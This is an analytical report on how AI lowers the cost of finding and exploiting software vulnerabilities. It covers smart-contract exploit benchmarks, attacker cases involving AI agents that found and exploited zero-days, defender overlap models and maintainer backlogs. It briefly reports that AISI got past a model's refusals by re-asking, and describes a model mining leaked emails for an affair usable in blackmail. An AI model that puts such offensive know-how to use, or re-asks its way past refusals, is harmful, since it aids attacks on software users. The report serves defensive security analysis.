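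AI could also raise the profit per victim, the other side of the formula. Attackers who use ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, treat most victims alike because reading each one's files would take too long. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the emails of 150 employees of Enron, a bankrupt energy company, and it correctly identified one who was having an affair. Processing the full set would have cost several thousand dollars. At $3,000, that is $20 per person, so blackmail based on such secrets would have to bring in more than $20 per person on average to be profitable. Cheaper models could search the same emails for passwords and card numbers for $60 to $100, or about 40 to 67 cents per person.

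### Smart contracts, where the takings are also in dollars

For most software, the profit per victim is a guess. Smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move cryptocurrency automatically, are an exception because a flaw in one may let an attacker take the money directly. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working in a research programme with Anthropic, published SCONE-bench, a test built from 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited. AI models attacked simulated copies of these contracts, and the score was the amount of money they stole.

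The researchers also searched for new flaws. They started with 9.4 million contracts deployed on one blockchain over six months and kept the 2,849 that had public source code, recent trading and at least $1,000 available on exchanges, among other conditions. GPT-5 made one attempt at each.

| GPT-5's search of new contracts | Result |
|---|---|
| Contracts scanned | 2,849 |
| Total cost of the runs | $3,476 |
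| Average cost per run | $1.22 |
| Vulnerable contracts found | 2 |
| Cost per vulnerable contract | $1,738 |
| Average simulated revenue per exploit | $1,847 |
| Average profit per exploit | $109 |

The total profit was $218, enough to pay for about two hours of an expert's time. It depended heavily on the date. One flaw was worth about $2,500 when GPT-5 found it in October, but it would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when there was more money to take. The other was worth about $1,200, less than the average cost of finding a flaw.

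Two finds are also too few to estimate the cost reliably. A 95% confidence interval for the expected number of finds runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, which puts the cost per vulnerable contract between $480 and $14,000. The search was near break-even, and a repeat could easily have lost money.

A real attacker could also lose the money to a faster one. Four days after the agent found the smaller flaw, someone else exploited it on the live blockchain and took about $1,000. If two equally good attackers search the same contracts and the first to exploit a flaw takes all the money, each can expect to take about $924 per flaw, well below the $1,738 cost.

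Xiao and colleagues expect the cost to fall sharply, partly because newer models need fewer tokens. They compared four generations of Claude models and give two figures for the fall in the median number of tokens per successful exploit, 70.2% and 65.8%. The same number of tokens would therefore produce either 3.4 or 2.9 times as many successful runs. They also give an average fall of 22% per generation, which appears to be 65.8% divided by three. Compounded over three steps, a 65.8% fall is about 30% per generation.

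Those token counts cover only successful runs, but 2,847 of the 2,849 runs on new contracts failed. At the average price, the two successes cost $2.44 of the $3,476 total, so making only successful runs cheaper would hardly have changed the total. The cost per vulnerable contract will fall a lot only if failed runs also get cheaper, if models succeed on contracts they now miss, or if attackers skip contracts they are unlikely to exploit. A filter that removed half the contracts but kept both vulnerable ones would have halved the cost per vulnerable contract to $869 and raised the average profit from $109 to $978.

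Results on the benchmark's older contracts suggest that a low cost of discovery is a poor predictor of how much an attacker can take. On contracts that real attackers exploited after the models' training data ended, the best models' simulated revenue doubled about every 1.3 months, but two contracts accounted for 92% of the money. Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million of its $3.7 million total from one of them, while GPT-5 took $1.12 million from the same contract. A success rate would count both runs equally. Xiao and colleagues found that the amount stolen depended mainly on how much money the contract held, and found no meaningful link to the complexity of its code.

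### Cheaper ways in

Attackers also weigh new flaws against stolen passwords and other ways in. Suppose getting into a particular company costs $500 with a stolen password (counting the ones that don't work), $800 with a convincing phone call to the help desk, and $20,000 with a new flaw. If the cost of the flaw falls by 90% to $2,000, the attacker still uses the password. If it falls by another 90% to $200, the flaw becomes the cheapest option. The cost of discovery has then fallen by 99%, but the cost of getting in has fallen by only 60%, from $500 to $200.

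The argument is weaker for attacks on many targets at once. A $20,000 flaw that gives an attacker access to 100 companies costs $200 per company, which was already cheaper than getting passwords for each company separately.

According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), 31% of breaches began with a software vulnerability, making it the most common way in. The figure was 20% the year before (Security Point Break, 2026). The share that began with stolen credentials fell to 13%, partly because Verizon had moved some cases into a new category. Stolen credentials still played some part in 39% of breaches, according to CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*.

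Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, has similar figures for the intrusions it investigated in 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that 32% began with an exploit, 11% with a deceptive phone call and 6% with a phishing email. But in attacks on cloud services, phone calls accounted for 23%, stolen credentials for 16% and exploits for only 6%, according to SecurityWeek.

So about two-thirds of break-ins started without an exploit, and the remaining third includes attacks on flaws that were already public. Nobody has to pay to find those flaws, and attackers can use them until owners install the patch. CPO Magazine reports that Verizon's researchers blame the rise in exploitation more on slow patching than on AI. Turning public flaws into exploits is also getting cheap. OpenAI built 948 working Linux exploits for $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each, according to The Hacker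 News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026).

These statistics cannot show how attackers responded to the cheap searches of 2026, because Verizon's data end in October 2025 and Mandiant's at the end of that year, months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Kutscher does not consider the breaches of 2025 to be the direct result of AI. Verizon found that attackers mainly used AI to automate techniques defenders already knew, but warned that this finding might be out of date, according to Devdiscourse's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says*.

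AI also makes other ways of breaking in cheaper, such as phishing. If it halves the cost of both phishing and finding vulnerabilities, attackers can afford more of both but have no new reason to switch from one to the other.

### What attackers have done so far

In May 2026, Google described the first zero-day exploit held by criminals that it believed was developed with AI. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), several prominent criminals were planning to use it against many targets at once. Google warned the software's maker and thinks it may have stopped the attack.

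The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page. It let an attacker skip two-factor authentication, the check that follows a password, because a developer had written an exception for certain trusted requests into the code. Google was highly confident that AI had helped to find the flaw and write the exploit. The evidence it published was the style of the exploit script, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. This style is better evidence that a model wrote the exploit than that a model found the flaw.

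The exploit worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password, so a new flaw doesn't always replace a stolen password. This one would have made stolen passwords more valuable by opening accounts that the second check had protected.

A later case involved MONAI Label, a much less popular free program that research teams use to label medical scans. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) describes how, in September, an attacker's AI agents found a flaw in the program that let them write files to a university's server without logging in. They reached that point in about 11 minutes. In a separate session, they planted a file that the server later ran, which gave them full control.

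Amazon's investigators learned this from the attacker's own control panel, which was on the internet without a password. The panel ran Cairn, an open-source system that coordinates AI agents for security testing. The attacker had chosen the targets and told the agents to take control of a server, and the agents chose the methods.

The agents had also tried simpler ways in. Greig (2026) reports in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* that one attempt, which included an attack through the well-known Log4Shell flaw, failed after 148 actions over 16 hours. Another spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of credentials and also failed. If the agents cost about $11 an hour, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in AISI's network test, the 11 minutes cost $2 and the roughly 48 hours of activity about $520. The true figures could be quite different, since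 several agents may have worked at once and they may have used another model.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues predicted that criminals would make money from flaws in software that few people use, but neither the MONAI Label attack nor Google's case quite fits. MONAI Label is obscure, as predicted, and its users were poorly placed to respond. *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US government told its agencies to patch the flaw. Three days before that report, the newest version available to install still dated from 2024 and contained the flaw. But the attack doesn't look motivated by profit. Amazon linked it to China with moderate confidence, partly because of the choice of targets, and did not establish whether a government was involved. The criminals in Google's case did want many victims, but they had picked a popular program.

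Attackers also use AI on flaws that are already public. Google reported in November that an AI system had exploited patched flaws in real attacks without human input (summarised in Markovic (2026), *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). Google's May report describes APT45, a North Korean group, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and test exploits for them. Neither required finding a new flaw, so a falling cost of discovery would not have predicted either.

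John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that for every zero-day his team can trace to AI, there are probably many more.

### Which attackers are limited by cost

Dollar cost matters most to criminals who have small budgets and expect to take in little money. The search of new smart contracts would have made no profit if each flaw had cost $109 more to find. Such criminals might search at a cost of $170 but not at $1,700.

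Attackers may pay less than the list price for tokens. Google describes criminals who register accounts automatically and abuse free trials to get cheaper access to premium models. Some of them may therefore have passed the break-even point earlier than one would calculate from public prices.

An established extortion group that expects a large ransom has less reason to care whether a flaw costs $200 or $20,000. Its main constraint is time. Hultquist explains in Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) that extortionists have to reveal themselves to their victims, so they can't use a zero-day quietly for long. Their best option is to hit many targets quickly. Cheaper flaws would help such a group mainly by letting it switch to a new one after defenders patch the last.

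Dollar cost seldom limits governments. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues left them out of the model because they already have the resources they need. A buyer that can pay $5 million for a phone exploit gains little by saving a few thousand dollars on the search. Spies also need to stay hidden, and in Mandiant's investigations the median espionage intrusion went unnoticed for 122 days, compared with 14 days for all intrusions. Cheaper searches could make espionage harder if other people find and report the same flaws sooner.

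AI can still help governments by saving expert time. Google judged that APT45's collection of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI, and the operator of Cairn could leave the agents to work through a target alone. If a search that took a team six weeks now takes two days at the same price, a government can go after many more targets even though the cost per finding hasn't changed.

Using AI can also make an attacker's work less secret. The open control panel let Amazon see the Cairn operator's instructions and a record of what the agents had done. Attackers who use a commercial model leave their prompts with its provider, which is how Google could describe APT45's prompts. An attacker who cares most about secrecy may prefer to run an open-weight model on private machines, even if it costs more per finding.

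## What do defenders do as the cost falls?

Defenders can run the same searches as attackers, and a flaw is useless to attackers once every user has installed a fix for it. The danger therefore comes from flaws that attackers have found and defenders haven't, and the number of these can rise or fall as searching gets cheaper.

### When both sides search more

Suppose a program has N flaws. Attackers find a share a of them, and defenders independently find a share d and fix everything they find. Attackers keep:

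N × a × (1 − d)

If the cost falls equally for both sides, they might each find the same share. The table shows what happens with 1,000 flaws.

| Share each side finds | Flaws attackers find | Flaws attackers keep |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 48 |
| 25% | 250 | 188 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 |
| 75% | 750 | 188 |
| 90% | 900 | 90 |

A price cut that raises the share of flaws each side finds from 5% to 50% leaves attackers with five times as many usable flaws. Further cuts help defenders, but slowly. When each side finds 90%, attackers still have almost twice as many usable flaws as they had at 5%. Both sides would have to find 95% to bring the number back down to its starting level of 48.

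In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modelled ground invasions and cyberattacks. They found that when both sides invest more, the extra investment favours the attacker at low levels of spending and the defender at high levels, which they called offensive-then-defensive scaling. Cheaper searches have the same effect as more investment, because each side's budget buys more of them.

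In June 2026 Chauvin, who co-wrote Epoch AI's assessment of Mythos Preview, applied a similar idea to AI. When searching depends on scarce experts, attackers and defenders each examine only a small part of the world's code and seldom find the same flaws, which Chauvin calls sparse sampling. Fuzzing didn't change this pattern much, because people had to set up each fuzzer. AI can search widely with little preparation, which makes dense sampling possible for the first time. Defenders could then find nearly everything that attackers find.

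Chauvin's best guess was that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and fuzzing, had already found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code it had reviewed. If attackers also found 75%, they would have 188 flaws in every 1,000 that defenders had missed, and that number would already be past its peak. This applies only to reviewed code, and only if defenders have fixed the flaws they found. Chauvin expected defenders to benefit in the long run, after a rough 2026 and 2027.

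### How often two people find the same flaw

The model assumes that the two sides search independently. In practice some flaws are easier to find than others, so both sides tend to find the easy ones. Two studies from 2017 measured how often this happened when people did most of the searching.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart of RAND studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders would discover about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in such a collection within a year. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris examined records of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in browsers and other widely used software and found that 15–20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year.

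At a constant 5.7% a year, outsiders would take about 12 years to find half of an attacker's collection of flaws. At 20%, they would take about three. The studies probably differ because RAND's covered secret flaws that were good enough to make into exploits, while the others covered flaws that people had reported in very popular programs.

AI should raise these rates if both sides use the same models. Suppose each side finds half of 1,000 flaws, and defenders have already found 80% of the flaws attackers find. Attackers then have 100 flaws that defenders missed, instead of the 250 they would have if the two sides' finds were independent. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, expects a lot of overlap. After Anthropic sent the project 45 suspected vulnerabilities in one email, Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, wrote that someone else would probably have found and reported them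 if Anthropic had not.

Different AI searches of the same code find only some of the same bugs. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes how the internet infrastructure company searched its own code with several models, each of which found a different share of the bugs. A single run found only about half the bugs that several runs would, and mostly the simpler ones. A defender who searches once can therefore miss many bugs that an attacker with the same model would find.

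Repeating the search helps a lot. Cloudflare's later passes concentrate on thinly tested parts of the code and each cost about half as much as the first. If every pass found half of the remaining flaws, five passes would cost three times as much as one and leave 31 of every 1,000 flaws. An attacker who made one pass would find about 16 of those. Real searches would do worse, since the remaining flaws are harder to find.

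Attackers can also avoid the overlap on purpose. Chauvin notes that they already look for code that fuzzers don't reach, and OSS-Fuzz publishes reports showing where that code is. Attackers could also use an unusual model or search software that no defender has scanned.

There is little direct evidence of how often people now rediscover flaws found by AI. Anthropic's records show a sudden rise in "duplicates", a label the company uses when its own models have found one bug twice. The rise therefore doesn't show how often other people find the same flaws, although VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) treats it as a sign that others were finding them first.

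### New code brings new flaws

Better searching can greatly reduce the number of flaws in software, but some will remain for attackers to find as long as programmers keep adding more. Suppose new code adds 100 flaws a year, and defenders remove the same share of all the flaws every year. The total settles when removals equal additions, at 100 divided by that share. It is 2,000 if defenders remove 5% a year, 200 if they remove half and about 111 if they remove 90%.

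Searching code before its release would stop many new flaws from reaching users. Breunig expects programmers to add a "hardening" phase, in which an AI looks for ways to attack new code until the budget runs out. But Cloudflare found that a model left to patch code freely may break unrelated features or introduce dozens of new bugs, so a person there reviews every patch.

Curl offers a small test of how many flaws remain. Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability there in the spring. In October, Stenberg announced an early release to fix 22 more, including one of high severity (*Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, 2026). The project had published only two other high-severity vulnerabilities since 2021. This is compatible with Chauvin's estimate, which covers only severe flaws, but it shows that code can still contain many flaws after a strong model finds almost none.

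### What Project Glasswing's partners found

Project Glasswing gave defenders a chance to search for vulnerabilities before attackers had a comparable model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the first month, and several said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities for a single Firefox release. The programme later added about 150 organizations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

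Anthropic itself also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By late May, the model had flagged 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity.

How many of the reports were wrong depended on who was checking and what they counted as an error.

| Who checked | Reports | Share found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outside firms and Anthropic, May | 1,752 that the model rated high or critical | 9.4% weren't real; 37.6% weren't confirmed as high or critical |
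| Outside firms, November | 6,376 of all severities | 5.8% weren't real |
| Palo Alto Networks | Findings in its own products | About 30% at first |
| Cloudflare's validation agents | Findings in its own code | 40% at first, later 11% |
| curl's maintainers, autumn | 25 that they had assessed | 76% weren't vulnerabilities |

The figure for Palo Alto Networks, a security company, comes from Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*. The company used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to find 75 bugs, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month. Its error rate fell as it gave the models more information about its systems. Cloudflare considered its false-positive rate better than that of human testers, but the percentages in the table describe an AI checking another AI's work.

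The curl figure comes from VulnCheck, which says that curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed the other nine. The reports came from OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that sends its findings to projects without human review. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that the figure is based on a LinkedIn post by Stenberg, which Cornelißen could not view.

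The 5.8% and the 76% differ at least partly because the outside firms were counting real bugs, while the curl team was deciding which ones were security problems. The same distinction applies to the 112 Firefox reports.

Removing duplicates can be as important as removing errors. Cloudflare's main search system produced 20,799 raw candidates, of which about 12,057 passed validation. Findings from another tool brought the total to 13,841, but 5,442 of those were duplicates and 1,154 belonged elsewhere or posed little risk, which left 7,245 for engineers to fix. Dividing Cloudflare's search bill by the number of raw candidates would make the cost of each useful finding look like just over a third of what it was.

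### Finding outruns fixing

Anthropic's May and November counts for open-source software show where work accumulates. The daily rates below are averages over the 164 days between the two counts.

| | 22 May | 2 November | Added per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 3 |

In November, 4,458 reported flaws had no known patch. At the average rate since May, maintainers would need almost four years to fix them all, even if Anthropic sent no more. The true backlog is smaller, because Anthropic misses some quiet fixes and maintainers will reject some of the reports. Maintainers have patched 629 flaws. VulnCheck's count of 217 is too low because, as Cornelißen explains, it includes only flaws with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger.

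Maintainers seem to fix serious flaws first. By late May they had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported, or 14%, compared with 6% of all reported flaws. A patch for a serious flaw took two weeks on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reporting.

Companies that own their code can patch it much faster. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, or about 100 a day. Cloudflare says it can patch the most serious flaws in a typical repository in five days and the rest in 15 to 20. These companies pay people to fix their own software, whereas many open-source maintainers are volunteers.

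Adding the share of findings that defenders have actually fixed, f, changes the overlap model considerably:

Flaws attackers keep = N × a × (1 − d × f)

Suppose attackers and defenders each independently find 75% of 1,000 flaws. If defenders fix everything they find, attackers keep 188. If defenders fix only 12% of what they find, roughly the share of Anthropic's reports that maintainers had patched by November, attackers keep about 680. At that rate of fixing, the attackers' stock no longer peaks, but keeps growing as searches get cheaper until both sides find every flaw.

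So far, attackers appear to have used few of the flaws that Anthropic found. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, attributed 442 CVEs to Anthropic and knew of attacks using only two of them. It takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But attackers are known to have used only about 1% of all vulnerabilities catalogued in 2025. At that rate, they would have used about four of the 442, and two is too close to four to show that these flaws are less useful to attackers than others.

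### Ten reports a day

In one week of October, curl received about ten vulnerability reports a day, and Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Daniel's week* that he spent most of the week sorting, fixing and dismissing them. If each report takes half an hour to two hours to check, as Pesoli and colleagues assumed for Firefox, a day's reports would take 5 to 20 hours, which is a full-time job or more before anybody writes a fix.

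The curl project responded by giving up some secrecy. Since 26 October, it has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anybody can help assess and fix them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that the key maintainers were all overloaded and that the project had to act to survive. More than 90% of recent submissions had been below high severity, so the change applies to most reports. Public reporting also lets attackers read about these flaws before a fix exists, including any whose severity the maintainers have underrated.

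Work that maintainers can't do often passes to other people. Górny (2026), who packages software for Gentoo, a version of Linux, describes this in *The next circle of security hell*. When one project becomes unreliable, the people who depend on it have to do more of the work. Even a doubtful report can create work if it already has a CVE number and a high severity score, because users' security scanners keep flagging it until somebody deals with it.

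### A fix can help attackers first

As with the FreeBSD flaw, attackers can start from a public fix. Crosley recounts an Anthropic experiment in which a researcher gave the public details of a Chrome fix to GLM-5.3-Flash, a cheap Chinese model. The model produced a working chain of exploits in eight hours for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention. Organizations take a median of 43 days to install patches, according to Verizon's data.

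Sometimes users have no patch to install even though the fix is public. Developers usually fix the newest version of their code first and then copy the fix into older versions that people still use, but they can forget to copy it. An attacker can then read the fix in the new code and exploit the flaw in the old version. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses research into these missing fixes, which used to be very hard to find and are now easy to find.

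Keeping a flaw secret until the patch is ready has also become harder. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can build exploits from small public clues, so projects need to release fixes faster. Faster releases conflict with the needs of users who test each update before installing it, and some older devices can't accept updates at all.

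When a defender finds and publishes a flaw, the danger can increase for users whose devices remain unpatched, because anyone can now look up a flaw that nobody knew about before. Firewalls and other layers of defence are then more useful to these users than another search for flaws.

### Is security a spending contest?

Breunig argued in April that defenders must now spend more tokens finding exploits than attackers spend using them. Breunig compared this to "proof of work", in which cryptocurrency miners compete by doing more computation. On this view, the contest continues even when tokens are cheap, because they are cheap for both sides and attackers will keep spending as long as an exploit is worth the money.

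The overlap model can show how much outspending helps. Suppose every run, by either side, has the same chance of finding a particular flaw, and defenders make k times as many runs as attackers. If q is the chance that all the attackers' runs miss the flaw, the chance that attackers find it and defenders don't is:

(1 − q) × q^k

That chance is small for very easy flaws, because defenders find them too, and for very hard ones, because attackers also miss them. The table shows the chance at the level of difficulty where it is highest.

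| Defenders' spending compared with attackers' | Highest chance that only attackers find a given flaw |
|---|---|
| One-tenth | 72% |
| Equal | 25% |
| Twice as much | 15% |
| Ten times as much | 3.5% |

Spending more protects defenders, but they gain no sudden advantage when they begin to outspend attackers. Even if defenders spent ten times as much as attackers, a program with 100 flaws of the difficulty worst for defenders would still have three or four that only attackers had found, and an attacker may need just one.

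The programmer antirez, who created the database Redis, rejects the comparison with proof of work. Enough computation always solves a miner's puzzle, but he argues that a model that can't understand a flaw won't find it however many times it runs, because its runs start to repeat the same ideas. The limit is then the model's intelligence, so the side with earlier access to a better model wins.

His example is the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, which depends on a missing check, an arithmetic overflow and a later step in the code working together. He reports that the weaker models he tried sometimes identified one of these parts but not how they combined. This is one programmer's test, and AISLE's results with small models suggest the opposite. Part of the disagreement is over whether a vague but correct suspicion counts as finding the flaw.

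AISI's network tests support both views. The strongest models kept making progress up to the limit of 100 million tokens, as Breunig says. But the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 only up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled, as antirez would expect. So spending more money helps if the model is good enough for the task, but otherwise it may do nothing.

For many defenders, tokens are also no longer the main expense. Crosley describes an exercise in July in which AISI searched a copy of its own research platform for vulnerabilities. One model found a five-step attack for under £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. AISI's most experienced engineers had to pick out the most important reports. A defender in that position might gain very little from doubling its token budget.

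### The defenders' advantages

A company searching its own private software has the source code, which an outside attacker usually lacks, and knows how its systems are set up. Cloudflare's agents consult internal documents and settings to work out which flaws an attacker could reach in practice, so engineers can fix the most dangerous ones first. Much of this advantage disappears for open-source software, because attackers can read the same code.

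Early access gives defenders a head start, but perhaps only of a few months. Project Glasswing began in April, and by the end of August anyone could download GLM-5.3, which built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on a public test, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. In the overlap model, if defenders find half the flaws while attackers find only 5%, attackers are left with 25 of every 1,000 flaws. If attackers later also find half, they are left with 250. Defenders get the full benefit of the head start only if they keep searching and users install the fixes in time.

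Early access also went mainly to the makers of popular software. In their essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and David Lie warn that this leaves out medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems. Models may do worse on such unfamiliar software, but an attacker who knows the field could make up for that. Schneier and Lie want researchers and specialists in those fields to have access too, and object to one company deciding whose systems come first.

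Defenders' largest advantage may be that one fix can protect every user. If 1,000 companies depend on the same library, a $10,000 search costs them $10 each. If each company had an AI write its own replacement, as some programmers now suggest, each would pay for its own search. Willison (2026), commenting on Breunig's essay, argues that open-source libraries become more valuable for this reason. Breunig adds that popular libraries also attract more spending by attackers, since one flaw lets them into many systems.

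### Who pays for volunteer-run software?

Each of those 1,000 companies would gain from the search even if others paid for it, so they may all wait for someone else to pay. AI developers have covered some of the cost. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the company had donated $4 million to open-source security organizations by August. It then announced $35 million in credits for using its models to find and patch flaws in open-source software.

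Credits pay for tokens, but maintainers are mostly short of time. At the $50 to $500 per report that Pesoli and colleagues assumed, checking the 5,087 reports Anthropic had sent by November would cost about $250,000 to $2.5 million. The $4 million in donations would cover that if it all went to the people checking the reports, but they would still have to write, test and release the fixes. Credits can help with drafting patches, but somebody who knows the code still has to decide whether to accept each one, and training more people to do that takes time even when there is money for it.

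Anthropic's OSS Scanner searches open-source software for vulnerabilities for free. Anthropic created the service because it couldn't check its findings fast enough, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Enrolled projects get the reports sooner but have to check them themselves. *OSS Scanner* (2026) therefore recommends the service for projects that can already keep up with reports of serious vulnerabilities, and acknowledges that many can't.

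## How would the cost be tracked as a risk indicator?

The costs reported so far come from one-off campaigns, apart from Xint's two figures for the same V8 flaw. To track the cost, someone would have to repeat the same search on a schedule, perhaps every three months. A tracker needs two series, one for code that never changes and one for the latest versions. In the first, a fall in cost means that searching has become cheaper. In the second, the cost also depends on how many flaws defenders have removed and programmers have added.

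### A frozen set of old code

For the frozen series, testers choose software versions with known flaws and keep using those versions. Each new model searches the same code with the same tools and limits, and the testers divide the cost of the search by the number of known flaws found. *CyberGym* (2025), a test built from 1,507 known vulnerabilities in 188 software projects, could supply the code. In its main task, the model receives a description of a flaw and must produce an input that triggers it, so testers would have to withhold the descriptions to measure the cost of finding flaws.

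Old flaws are a weaker test because a model may have read about them during training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes this problem in ExploitBench, which tests whether models can write exploits for known vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers, so it built another version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently. The scores below come from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The last column assumes that each score is the share of runs that succeeded and that both models' runs cost the same.

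| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Implied fall in cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% | 21.5% |
| Version with recent flaws | 11.5% | 39.0% | 70.5% |

The original test overstated how well both models did on recent flaws and showed little of the improvement from one model to the next. Memory may not explain the whole gap between the two tests, since the recent flaws could be harder.

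Testers can reduce the problem by keeping the set private and replacing old flaws with newer ones. Each time they change the set, they should run one model on both versions. If the model finds flaws at $100 each on the old set and $250 each on the new one, they can multiply results from the new set by 0.4 to continue the series without a false jump. Statistics offices do something similar when they change the goods in a price index.

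Using the same scaffold every time also has a drawback, because attackers will switch to better ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives the success rate with whichever scaffold worked best. That rate is closer to what a capable attacker could achieve, but it mixes improvements in the model with improvements in the scaffold. A tracker could publish results for both the fixed scaffold and the best one.

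### A live series on current code

For the live series, testers search the latest versions of a fixed list of programs and count only unreported flaws, which a model can't have memorised. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a similar test. Models attack current phones, databases and other real systems with no planted flaws, and they succeed only by reaching a fixed goal, such as reading hidden text. Irregular keeps a dated record of the exact software, settings and goals for each version of the test.

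Current code is hard to use for tracking because it keeps changing. Irregular compares models only if they ran on the same snapshot at the same time. Even on one snapshot, a June run and a September run aren't comparable, because somebody may have published the relevant flaws in between.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results show how large the effect can be. It solved 19 of 197 challenges (9.6%) in its first assessment and 34 of 226 (15%) when Irregular later compared it with GPT-6 Astra. If a run cost the same both times, the cost per success fell by 36% without any change of model.

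Current code can also come with hints about its flaws. In one test, Sol noticed a fix that developers had added to a program's public code 55 minutes before the test began. The installed version still had the flaw, and Irregular reports that Sol completed its attack within five hours of the fix. A real attacker could do the same, so such cases are relevant to risk, but a live series should count them separately because the developers had already found the flaw.

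Testers can separate the effect of better models from the effect of cleaner code by running the previous model again. Suppose model A costs $500 per finding in January. In April, A costs $1,000 per finding on the current code, while the new model B costs $400. The published cost has fallen by 20%, which combines a doubling in A's cost with a 60% saving from switching to B. The doubling probably overstates how much cleaner the code has become, because defenders have fixed the flaws that A was good at finding.

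This method works only while the old model is still available. AISI points out that providers can't change or withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so such a model would be a good fixed reference.

| Frozen series | Live series | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost falls | Cost falls | Searching is improving faster than defenders are removing flaws |
| Cost falls | Cost holds steady or rises | Defenders are keeping up, at least in the programs on the list |
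| Cost holds steady | Cost falls | New code is bringing in more flaws |
| Cost holds steady | Cost rises | Defenders are clearing out flaws with the tools they already have |

### Rules for counting

Suppose a tester spends $60,000 each quarter on the live series and gets these invented results.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Critical findings | 5 | 5 |
| Other findings | 55 | 195 |
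| Cost per finding, all severities | $1,000 | $300 |
| Cost per critical finding | $12,000 | $12,000 |

The average cost per vulnerability has fallen by 70%, but only because the model found more minor flaws. Each severity class therefore needs its own figure. Because a searcher can't pay to find only the critical flaws, that figure is the full $60,000 divided by the number of findings in the class.

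Five findings are too few for a precise figure. The 95% confidence interval for the cost per critical finding runs from about $5,100 to $37,000, so the true cost could halve undetected. Narrowing the range to about 20% either way would take roughly 100 critical findings, which would cost $1.2 million at $12,000 each. The frozen series can be more precise for less money, since testers can run a model on the same flaws as often as they like. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps a test running where the results are uncertain and stops it once they are precise enough.

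The table lists the other rules a tracker would need, in addition to the reporting fields that Pesoli and colleagues proposed.

| Rule | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Publish tokens as well as dollars | Mistaking a price cut for a better model |
| Include campaigns that found nothing | Counting only the lucky targets |
| Report refusals | Treating a model as cheap because it declined the hard tasks |
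| Have outsiders confirm the findings | Counting errors, duplicates and cheating as successes |
| Track the cheapest capable model as well as the strongest | Overstating what an attacker has to pay |

The cost can depend heavily on the model. AISI compared pairs of models on tasks that both solved every time. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 1/45 as much. In another, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI overcame this by asking again a few times.

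The cheaper model could already do these tasks reliably, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did much worse on AISI's simulated network. A model should therefore count as "capable" only in the severity classes where it has succeeded several times.

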